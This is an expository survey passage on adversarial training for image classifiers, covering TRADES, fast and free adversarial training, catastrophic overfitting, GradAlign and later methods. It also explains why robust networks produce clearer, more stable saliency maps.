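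"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" (2019) gives an example of how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, and let the label alternate between stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, so its robust error equals its natural error, which is 50%.

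Gradient descent can't minimise either part directly, because counts of right and wrong answers have no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore proved an upper bound on the robust error that has a useful gradient, and TRADES minimises an expression based on that bound. The ordinary loss replaces the natural error, and a penalty on disagreement between the outputs for x and a nearby x′ replaces the boundary error. In the striped example, a very weak penalty gives the first classifier and a very strong one gives the second.

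For more than two classes, disagreement means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains that, in practice, the program finds x′ with a few steps of projected gradient ascent on this divergence. TRADES offers a better balance between the two errors, and Zhang and colleagues used it to win a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

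*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Ordinary training gave 94.64% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Ten-step adversarial training gave 81.53% and 48.33%, and TRADES gave 82.11% and 50.16%. Clean accuracy was therefore 12.5 points lower with TRADES than with ordinary training. The TRADES network misclassified 17.9% of the original pictures (its natural error) and classified at least another 31.9% correctly but too close to a decision boundary to withstand attack (its boundary error). Training took 3.50 hours with the TRADES penalty and 2.34 hours with adversarial training, the method it modifies.

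Bigger networks and more training data give much better results. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported about 74% under AutoAttack in 2024, using a far larger network and synthetic training images. The task is much harder with ImageNet's thousand classes, where the network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 51.58% even with the limit halved to 4/255.

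Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, still describe a significant loss of clean accuracy as one of two main obstacles to using adversarial training. The other is that greater robustness to l-infinity changes usually means less robustness to l2 changes. As a remedy, they train separate copies of a network, one on clean pictures and another on adversarial ones, and average the copies' weights into a shared network. From time to time, each copy restarts from the shared weights so that the copies don't drift too far apart.

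### Counting network passes

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes per batch for ordinary training and five for training with a gradient penalty. By the same count, training with k attack steps needs 2(k + 1) passes per batch.

| Training | Passes per batch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 4 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 |
| PGD-3 | 8 |
| PGD-7 | 16 |
| PGD-10 | 22 |

A gradient penalty therefore needs 77% fewer passes than adversarial training with PGD-10 and 38% fewer than with PGD-3, but 25% more than with FGSM. Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty was still faster than their FGSM training, which used clean pictures as well as adversarial ones.

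The count is only a rough guide to training time. In You and Lee's tests, PGD-10 took 4.1 times as long as ordinary training, rather than the 11 times the count implies. Some work, such as loading images, doesn't grow with the number of attack steps, and an attack step needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the weights.

### Free and fast adversarial training

The one-step attack takes little computing time, but can it replace PGD? Researchers have tried two main ways to make the attack faster.

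Free adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, computes gradients for both the weights and the pixels in one backward pass. Computing the weight gradient already includes most of the computation needed for the pixel gradient, so the program can update both the weights and the perturbation after each pass. It repeats this several times on the same batch, which lets the perturbation build up as in PGD, and goes through the dataset fewer times to compensate. Because the weights change between steps, the perturbation is always based on a slightly outdated network.

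Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM and added a random start, in a method known as fast adversarial training. The perturbation is

δ = Π( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x + η)) )

where η is a random change within the limit, and α and Π are the step size and the projection, as in PGD. They recommended a step of 1.25ε. Training then needs only one attack step per batch.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and perturbation limits from 1/255 to 16/255. Up to 6/255, all the methods were almost equally robust. Above that, plain FGSM training collapsed. Adding a random start prevented this up to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Free adversarial training and two-step PGD also failed, though at higher limits. At 8/255, two-step PGD with a suitable step size worked well and was more robust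 than LLR with the same number of steps. This weakens the case for LLR, whose advantage over short attacks had rested partly on the failure of two-step training in Qin and colleagues' experiments.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, robustness collapses suddenly during training. In one run of FGSM training at 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd epoch, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had learned to resist the attack used in training but not a slightly better one.

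FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at x with the gradient at a random nearby point:

gradient alignment = E[ cos( ∇ₓ L(x), ∇ₓ L(x + η) ) ]

The value is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. During the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The loss had become so nonlinear that the gradient at x gave no useful direction for the attack. Training continued to lower the loss at the FGSM points, but these were no longer effective adversarial examples.

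Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by making the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD-10 to perturbations that change every value by exactly ε, up or down. This removed the variety, yet robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10. Their simpler explanation was that a random start followed by a step and a projection gives a smaller perturbation on average, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. At a limit of 8/255, the average size corresponds to an FGSM step of about 7/255. When training was stopped before a collapse, plain FGSM with that step reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% for FGSM with a random start, while plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%.

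They also traced one collapse to a single filter in a small network. The network had one convolutional layer of four filters, which are small patterns of weights that slide across the picture. During training, one filter became an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise, and its weights grew much larger than those of the others. Slight noise then switched on nearly half of this filter's inactive ReLU units, which changed the input gradient completely. Setting the filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Failures of robustness are rarely traced to a single component, and the researchers could not find such filters in deep networks.

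### GradAlign: a penalty that repairs a cheap attack

Since misaligned gradients make FGSM fail, Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalised the misalignment. Their method, GradAlign, adds

λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(x), ∇ₓ L(x + η) ) )

to the loss of FGSM training. The second gradient comes from a random point, so the penalty doesn't involve a search.

GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting at every perturbation limit tested, including 24/255 and 32/255, and in training runs of up to 200 epochs. Clean accuracy was the same as with PGD-10, and the gap in robust accuracy shrank. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM training did not collapse, so there was no catastrophic overfitting for GradAlign to prevent.

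GradAlign could not replace the attack used in training, because it depends only on the directions of the two gradients it compares, whereas gradient penalties and CURE also depend on gradient size. A steep linear classifier has perfectly aligned gradients and may still be very easy to fool. GradAlign keeps the loss close enough to linear for FGSM to find good adversarial examples, and training on those examples makes the network robust.

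GradAlign also removes most of FGSM's speed advantage. Its penalty contains input gradients at two points, so training needs double backpropagation and takes about three times as long as FGSM training. In later tests by You and Lee, GradAlign took 3.02 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for PGD-10, and produced a less robust network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion hoped that others would find a way to stabilise the gradients without double backpropagation.

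### Cheaper successors

Several later methods do this, mostly by changing the attack. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the FGSM step and doesn't clip the result back to the limit. FGSM-PGI stores each picture's perturbation and starts the next epoch's attack from it, so each epoch's single step can build on earlier ones. ELLE still penalizes departures from local linearity but with less computation. The table gives You and Lee's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with training times on one graphics card.

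| Training | Attack steps | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 94.64% | 0.00% | 0.57 |
| Free | 1 | 75.99% | 41.38% | 0.30 |
| FGSM, random start | 1 | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 |
| ELLE-A | 1 | 82.14% | 43.52% | 0.97 |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 |
| GradAlign | 1 | 82.93% | 45.75% | 3.02 |
| FGSM-PGI | 1 | 81.48% | 48.41% | 0.89 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |

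The times partly reflect differences between the programs. N-FGSM needs twice as many passes as ordinary training, so it would take longer if both ran equally efficient code. The accuracies are more reliable, and they show that a one-step attack with a good starting point can match ten steps of PGD.

You and Lee's own contribution is a different loss for the adversarial examples that any of these methods produces. Write f for the class scores before the softmax. The cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores with limited curvature, so the loss at a perturbed picture can't exceed

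L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · ∇_f L + ¼ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The method trains on this quadratic upper bound instead of the adversarial loss itself. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 2 and the wrong class 0, and an attack changes these to 0 and 1. The bound's three terms are 0.13, 0.36 and 1.25, which add up to 1.73, while the actual loss after the attack is 1.31. The gradient ∇_f L is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label, so the extra terms require no input gradient or double backpropagation.

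The last term is the same squared difference of scores that adversarial logit pairing uses. Pairing failed partly because training could reduce this term by shrinking all the scores. Here the complete sum stays above the adversarial loss, so a low sum means a low loss at the perturbed picture. The loss could still be high for stronger perturbations that the attack missed.

With this loss, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM, from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign and from 48.33% to 49.91% for PGD-10. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.2 points, and training took 0.1 to 0.3 hours longer. FGSM-PGI did not improve, and random-start FGSM fell from 43.34% to 38.48%. You and Lee suspect that smoothing the loss around poor adversarial examples reinforces the attack's errors.

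Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, sorted the pictures in each batch by the network's confidence in the correct class and raised the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the larger attacks on high-confidence pictures but was prone to catastrophic overfitting when they were applied to the lowest-confidence ones. Most of these low-confidence pictures were already misclassified, and attacking them harder apparently taught the network to use features of the perturbation instead of the object. With each batch divided more finely, into 32 groups, lowering the limit to 4/255 for the lowest-confidence group alone raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points.

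Their method therefore varies the limit between 4/255 and 12/255 with the network's confidence, and adjusts the labels of misclassified pictures. It also penalises the difference between the scores at the start and end of the attack step. On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 had 82.67% clean accuracy and 59.33% under PGD-50, the latter about four points more than the best earlier one-step methods. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 48.08%, slightly less than that of FGSM-PGI in the same tests. The 11-point gap between the two attacks is suspicious, because the gap was 3.5 points for PGD-10 training in You and Lee's tests, which also used a version of PGD-50. The large gain under PGD probably comes mostly from a loss that is harder for PGD to maximise, rather than from better protection.

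### From substitutes to supplements

All these recent methods combine a penalty with an attack. GradAlign and ELLE keep a one-step attack accurate, while the quadratic bound and the smoothing term of Zhao and colleagues add to the loss after an attack has produced its perturbation. The penalty can add little robustness. Without the smoothing term, Zhao and colleagues' network lost 1.7 points of accuracy under PGD-10 and 0.8 under a stronger attack, while its clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

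On CIFAR-10, an attack-free penalty now compares poorly with one-step adversarial training. CURE's published ResNet-18 had 33.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 45.17% for N-FGSM at the same clean accuracy of about 81%. Better training schedules might close part of this gap, as they did for CURE in the experiments of Qin and colleagues, but the penalty no longer has a clear advantage in computing time to offset its lower robustness. It is more promising at small perturbation limits and on networks with smooth activations, such as the Swin Transformers that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained on ImageNet.

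Researchers have not given up on attack-free penalties, though. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, propose one that doesn't even compute an input gradient. They start from the fact that a ReLU layer removes the negative part of its input z. If v is a vector of length one in the direction of that negative part, then

ReLU(z) = z − v(v · z)

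The forward pass therefore gives one direction v for each hidden layer. Multiplying v by the transposed weights of that layer and the layers before it turns it into a direction in the space of pictures. A network with L layers has only L − 1 of these directions for each picture, and the penalty makes the network less sensitive along them.

The directions seem to matter. On MNIST, attacks succeeded 28.01% of the time. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay along these directions reduced the success rate to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

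Networks trained with the penalty were as robust as networks trained with three-step PGD for l2 changes of up to 2% of the picture's l2 norm, and as robust as those trained with forty-step PGD for changes of up to 1.2%. Beyond these limits PGD-trained networks were more robust, because larger changes switch ReLU units on or off and the directions no longer describe the network. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST and make no claim about larger pictures. The penalty takes as much computing time as 2.8 PGD steps, which is less than three-step PGD training but more than one-step FGSM.

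## 2018 to 2026: why robust networks have clearer saliency maps

### Objects in the gradients

The input gradient of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like noise, but in adversarially trained networks it tends to trace the object in the picture. Tsipras and colleagues described this in 2018 as an unexpected benefit of robust training. A year earlier, Ross and Doshi-Velez had seen clear gradients in networks trained with a gradient penalty, but thought adversarial training made gradients only slightly clearer. They had used only one-step attacks in their adversarial training, which may explain the difference.

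In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested whether the effect comes from adversarial training in particular or from robustness in general. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a network robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the picture. They repeatedly changed a photograph to raise the score of some other class, up to an l2 distance of 40. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that is a typical change of about a tenth of the brightness range per value, which is easy to see. The photograph just became grainier with an ordinary ImageNet network, but features of the target class appeared with a smoothed or an adversarially trained one.

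When the smoothing used little noise, features of the target class appeared scattered across the photograph, while with more noise the procedure tended to produce a single object. Kaur and colleagues also generated pictures from random starting points. These resembled the intended class but often were not coherent as a whole. A "solar dish", for instance, consisted of several overlapping dishes.

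These pictures result from many gradient steps, so they are not direct evidence that a single saliency map is clear. Kaur and colleagues also estimated each gradient by averaging over 20 noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad cleans up the maps of ordinary networks in the same way, so some of the clarity may come from the averaging rather than from what the network learned.

### Alignment between a picture and its gradient

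For a linear classifier, a robust decision requires a gradient that resembles the picture. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from this case. Suppose that the classifier decides by the sign of the score x·z, where z is a list of weights. The gradient of the score is z, and the smallest l2 change that flips the decision is

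distance = |x·z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos(angle between x and z)|

Suppose a picture has two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.8), so its length is 1. If the weights are also (0.6, 0.8), the saliency map is a copy of the picture and the distance is 1, the largest possible. Weights of (1, 0) give a distance of 0.6, and weights of (1, −0.5), which look nothing like the picture, give 0.18.

Etmann and colleagues call the quantity |x·∇Ψ(x)| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖ the alignment, where Ψ is the score of the predicted class. In the linear example, the alignment and the distance are the same number. In deep networks they can differ, because these networks have biases (constants added in each layer) and a gradient that changes with the input.

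In ReLU networks, one can account for the biases exactly. Without them, doubling every pixel value would double every score, and any function that scales in this way satisfies Ψ(x) = x·∇Ψ(x). Biases add a remainder β. Now take the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of its closest rival, and write g for the gradient of this gap. The linear estimate of the distance to a change of decision is the gap divided by ‖g‖, so

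distance ≈ (x·g + β) / ‖g‖ ≤ |x·g| / ‖g‖ + |β| / ‖g‖

If the remainder is small, the distance can be large only if g is well aligned with the picture. But g is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, whereas a saliency map usually shows the gradient of one class score. Replacing g with that gradient adds another error term, which grows with the angle between the two gradients.

To test the relationship, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. They used double backpropagation, so their results concern a penalty computed from clean inputs rather than adversarial training. For each network, they attacked 1,000 pictures in three ways and recorded how large a change each attack needed. Median alignment rose steadily with median distance on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

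On MNIST, the individual pictures that needed the largest changes to alter the network's answer also had the best-aligned gradients. On ImageNet, there was no visible correlation between the two within a network, so a well-aligned gradient for one photograph does not indicate that the network's answer on that photograph is robust.

The ImageNet medians still rise together, seemingly in part because the penalty makes the network more like the linear example. The alignment term made up less than 55% of the right-hand side of the inequality in the least robust ImageNet network and almost 85% in the most robust. On MNIST, the remainder was negligible at first and became important only under strong penalties, at about the point where the alignment stopped rising.

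Alignment is also an imperfect measure of what people mean by a clear map. A gradient that copied the whole photograph, background included, would have perfect alignment without showing which part of the photograph mattered. In MNIST, background pixels are zero, so the gradient there contributes nothing to x·∇Ψ. A map that correctly marked where a missing stroke distinguishes a 3 from an 8 would therefore have lower alignment. Shifting the pixel values also changes the measure. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, though they expect the two to rise together for most kinds of picture.

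### Directions that lead away from real pictures

Another explanation relies on the data manifold, the thin, curved surface that real pictures occupy within the space of all possible arrangements of pixels. Almost all of those arrangements look like static. A small step along the surface changes one plausible picture into another, for instance by turning a dog's head, while a small step off it adds something that no photograph contains.

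In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) measured how far adversarial examples lie from this surface. They trained a generative network to compress and reconstruct pictures, and used the difference between a picture and its reconstruction as the distance. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks were closer to the surface than those made on ordinary networks. Training against stronger attacks brought them even closer.

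Kim and colleagues suggested that ordinary training tilts the decision boundary, so that a small step along a direction in which the data hardly vary can cross it. They suggested that adversarial training removes the tilt because it penalizes boundaries that are so easy to cross. They observed this with two flat clouds of points in two dimensions, but only conjectured that it also happens with real images.

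Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the idea precise. Let P be the projection onto the directions that run along the surface at x, and let f be the network's output for one class. The off-surface share of the gradient is

‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The off-surface share of the network's sensitivity compares how much the output changes under random noise u and under u_off, the part of the noise that points away from the surface:

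E( f(x + u_off) − f(x) )² / E( f(x + u) − f(x) )²

Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two shares are equal when the noise is normally distributed and very small. So if the gradient lies along the surface, small changes off the surface don't affect the network's output, and vice versa.

A robustness penalty treats all directions alike, but it can still make the network ignore directions in which the training data barely varies. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are practically always black. Take a linear network with output x₁ + 3x₂, where x₂ is a corner pixel that is zero in every training picture. Its gradient is (1, 3), so the corner pixel accounts for 9/10 of the gradient's squared length. Ordinary training never changes the weight of 3, because that weight has no effect on the loss when the pixel is always zero. A gradient penalty pushes both weights towards zero, and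 the cross-entropy loss counteracts this only for x₁, which helps to classify the digits. With a mild penalty, the gradient ends up close to (1, 0), and the noise in the corner of the saliency map disappears without any loss of accuracy.

Not everything along the surface matters for the classification. If dogs and cats appear in front of the same kinds of background, a classifier needs only the animal. Srinivas and colleagues call the part of the picture that carries information about the label the signal and the rest the distractor. They proved that the gradients of the best possible classifier, which uses the true probability of every class, are zero on the distractor. They hypothesize that gradients look right to people exactly when they cover only the signal.

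They tested the theory on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, trained with gradient penalties and other robustness methods at many strengths. They estimated the surface with another compress-and-reconstruct network. They judged the gradients without human raters by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, a generative network whose gradient shows how to make a noisy picture more plausible. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares a standard image network's responses to two pictures. Earlier work had found that LPIPS matches human judgements well.

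The results followed a similar course for the different training methods:

- With little or no penalty, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than to changes along it, and their gradients did not resemble those of the diffusion model.
- As the penalty grew, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. The networks remained accurate and their gradients became more like those of the diffusion model.
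- With a very strong penalty, sensitivity along the surface fell as well. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less similar again.

A penalty of intermediate strength gives the clearest gradients. Making a network as insensitive as possible to changes in its input degrades both its saliency maps and its accuracy.

The comparison with a diffusion model can't test the part of the hypothesis about signal and distractor, because the diffusion model's gradient covers the background too. To test that part, Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor and put noise on either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. This fits the hypothesis, but it is a single artificial example.

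Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training of a deep network removes off-surface sensitivity first. Some datasets also have no distractor, because with many varied classes the background can help predict the label. Even the best possible classifier could then have gradients across the whole image, and its maps would not single out the object.

### Removing pixels and retraining

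A gradient that looks like an object need not show what the network used. Kim and colleagues cite two methods for drawing saliency maps, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, that produce sharp pictures by partly reconstructing the input, regardless of the decision. To find out whether robust networks have more informative gradients or only prettier ones, they ran two tests on CIFAR-10:

- In remove-and-retrain, they replaced the pixels that the map rated most important with a constant value, trained a new network on the damaged pictures and measured its accuracy. A good map should cause a large drop.
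- In keep-and-retrain, they replaced the pixels that the map rated least important. A good map should cause a small drop.

Training a new network matters because the old one was not trained on damaged pictures and might fail for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues damaged between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained three networks for each setting and compared the results with those from damaging randomly chosen pixels.

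Maps generally scored better when networks were trained against stronger attacks. This held for both the gradient of the loss and the gradient multiplied by the picture, and the latter scored better overall. However, the plain gradient of networks trained against l2 attacks did not follow the trend in keep-and-retrain. With the same exception, better maps went with lower clean accuracy.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the gradient reflect the network's internal representation better. Their tests don't quite show that, because they measure the accuracy of a new network. If the original network relies on thousands of scattered pixels, a map that marks them correctly may score badly, since a new network can recover the same information from neighbouring pixels. A map that marks the whole object will score well, whatever the original network relied on. The tests do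 show that the maps of robust networks mark pixels that carry information about the class.

### Adding the same function to every score

A more basic objection concerns the class scores themselves. The softmax turns scores into probabilities by comparing them with each other, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. The amount can differ from picture to picture. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out what this does to saliency maps. If s(x) is any function of the picture and the new scores are

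z̃ₖ(x) = zₖ(x) + s(x) for every class k

then the probabilities, the predictions and the loss are the same as before, but the gradient of every score has changed by ∇s(x).

For example, if a two-class network has the scores 2x₁ and 0, the gradient of the first score is (2, 0), so the map correctly shows that only x₁ matters. Adding 5x₂ to both scores changes this gradient to (2, 5), so the map now highlights x₂, which still has no effect on the prediction.

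*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network, using Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps from gradients at the last convolutional layer. After the alteration, heat maps computed from the scores kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

The objection applies to any map drawn from a single class score before the softmax, a very common method. It doesn't apply to the gradient of the loss, of a log-probability or of the difference between two scores, because s(x) cancels in all three. So it doesn't affect the loss gradients in Kim and colleagues' tests. It does affect Etmann and colleagues' basic measure of alignment, but not their version that compares the predicted class with its closest rival.

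The choice of penalty matters here too. In the two-class example, adding 5x₂ raises the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 4 to 54, so a Jacobian penalty would discourage it, while a penalty on the gradient of the loss would not change.

Srinivas and Fleuret have a separate, weaker argument against loss gradients. If we add a tiny, rapid ripple ε · sin(mx) to the loss, with ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. Unlike the shift of the scores, this slightly changes the network's behaviour, and the gradient correctly describes the ripple's steep slopes. But the gradient is not useful for predicting the effect of input changes large enough to see. A gradient penalty would suppress most such ripples. A more practical weakness is that loss gradients are close to zero when the network is confident, so random effects of training can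 dominate them.

Score gradients can be arbitrary, but in practice they show some structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier contains a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. One can read exp(zₖ(x)) as proportional to the joint probability of picture x and class k. The gradient of zₖ then shows how to make x a more typical picture of class k, and it looks meaningful if this implicit model is close to the real distribution of pictures.

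To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They trained one with score matching, a training term that brings the implicit model closer to the data, and another with a term that does the opposite. They then generated pictures from each network by following its gradients, and counted how often an independent network recognised the intended class.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Generated pictures recognised |
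|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The gradient penalty lowered accuracy by 1.4 points but gave the best pictures, even though it has no term for the distribution of pictures. Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain this. The later theory of off-surface sensitivity offers an explanation: a penalty removes the parts of the gradient that point away from real pictures.

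Srinivas and Fleuret also replaced the pixels each map ranked least important with the picture's average value, this time without retraining. The maps from the gradient penalty and from score matching preserved accuracy best. Even when tested on the ordinary network, they did better than that network's own gradient. A gradient computed on one network contains information about another only through what the two have in common, so maps seem to do well on this test if they mark the informative parts of a picture, whichever network they come from. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients to interpret classifiers, but recommend that anyone who has to use them train the network with a gradient penalty or score matching.

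### Medical images and ratings by radiologists

Doctors have a practical reason to care whether a network bases its diagnosis on the right part of an image. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) applied adversarial training to skin-cancer detection. The robust network's saliency maps were much sharper than the ordinary network's and mostly highlighted the lesion. Fine-tuning the robust network with ordinary training seemed to sharpen them further, which would be odd if robustness alone made the maps clear. The paper compares the maps visually, and a map centred on the lesion could still leave out something else that influenced the diagnosis.

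*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020) reports that six experienced radiologists rated the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks as significantly more interpretable than those of ordinary ones. The maps were for X-rays, computed tomography and magnetic resonance images. Ratings rose further with dual batch normalisation, which processes clean and adversarial images along separate paths during training. With this technique and enough data, the robust networks were also as accurate as ordinary ones, unlike those in most studies of natural images. The researchers validated their results on 22,433 X-rays from another source.

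This study is better evidence than the pilot study with 11 people, because it used experts, real diagnostic images and adversarially trained networks. But it measured how interpretable the maps seemed to the radiologists, not whether the maps helped them notice a wrong diagnosis or predict when the network would fail. A plausible map could even make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

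An attacker can change a saliency map completely while hardly changing the picture, because the map depends on the curvature of the loss as well as on its slope. A small change δ to the picture turns the input gradient g into about g + Hδ, where H is the Hessian, and raises the loss by about g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ. The attacker chooses a δ that is perpendicular to g, so that g·δ is zero, and that points in a direction of high curvature. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1, the curvature along δ is 10 and δ has length 0.05. The loss rises by only 0.0125, which will rarely change the prediction. But the gradient gains a component of length 0.5, five times its original length, and turns by 79 degrees, so the new map is almost unrelated to the old one. With a curvature of 1, the same change would turn the gradient by 27 degrees.

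Gradient penalties therefore make a saliency map more stable only to the extent that they also reduce curvature, as Finlay and Oberman's penalty did. If a penalty shrank the gradient but left the curvature unchanged, the same attack would change the map's direction more.

One can also train a network directly against attacks on its saliency maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a penalty on the difference between the saliency map of a picture and that of a copy altered to disturb the map. On MNIST, this penalty made the maps much more stable with little effect on accuracy, and it also made the maps of unaltered digits clearer. The penalty requires a search for the alteration, so it takes no less computation than adversarial training.

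### Stable maps from a larger learning rate

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) propose training with a larger learning rate, instead of a penalty, to get stable maps. The learning rate sets the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. Large steps overshoot where the loss curves sharply as the weights change, so training tends to settle where the loss is flatter.

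Flatness with respect to the weights also limits curvature with respect to the picture. The first layer multiplies the picture by its weights, so a small change to those weights can have the same effect on the rest of the network as a small change to the picture. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this under fairly strong assumptions. One is that the loss is twice differentiable with respect to the input, which is not true everywhere in a ReLU network.

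They compared several methods on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and relates them to each other. They based sensitivity on how far an attacker can change the saliency map's direction, with a deduction for any change in the prediction. Sensitivity is 0 for a map that keeps its direction and at most about 2.

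| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

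Mehrpanah and colleagues call the method in the third row explicit curvature regularisation, but its formula is the squared norm of the input gradient of the cross-entropy, which is double backpropagation. It gave the highest accuracy on both networks, but training took about four times as long as with the larger learning rate alone, which was equally stable and only one point less accurate.

Robustness penalties rarely improve clean accuracy, and most of the seven-point gain over ordinary training probably comes from the larger learning rate. That change alone gained six points, so the ordinary network's learning rate was apparently too low. The comparison also measures only the stability of the saliency maps, not how well the networks' predictions withstand attack.

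The last row shows why maps shouldn't be judged by stability alone. Replacing the ReLU units of a trained ResNet-50 with smooth ones made its maps perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Vision transformers allow another kind of map, which shows the attention weight on each image patch. The softmax makes these weights add up to one. If the weights are always spread evenly, an attacker can't change the map much, but if the network can concentrate them on a few patches, an attacker may be able to shift them to others. Larger learning rates made the attention more concentrated, so the maps became more localised but also easier to manipulate. This is why methods that stabilised gradient maps often failed to stabilise attention maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by replacing the softmax with a form of attention whose weights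 need not add up to one. This worked well only with some activation functions, and it rules out starting from existing pretrained transformers.

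## 2019 to 2025: training for interpretable gradients to gain robustness

Robust networks tend to have input gradients that trace the object, probably because robust training removes sensitivity to changes that lead away from real pictures. To test whether sensible-looking gradients also make a network robust, several groups trained networks to have such gradients and then measured their robustness.

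### Copying the saliency maps of a robust network

This kind of training needs a target that defines a sensible gradient. Noack and colleagues took their targets from an adversarially trained network, the teacher. Their method, interpretation regularisation, minimises

cross-entropy − λ_d · cos(g, I) + λ_m · ‖g‖₂

where g is the gradient of the correct class's score and I is the target map for the same picture. The cosine ignores the size of g, so the last term limits that separately. To make a target, they averaged the teacher's gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does. They then set every value within one standard deviation of the map's mean to zero, which left only the strongest values.

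They reasoned that a network has to be sensitive to something in its input in order to classify it. If training limits that sensitivity, the network should rely on features that small perturbations can't change. Noack and colleagues conjectured that people find these features meaningful.

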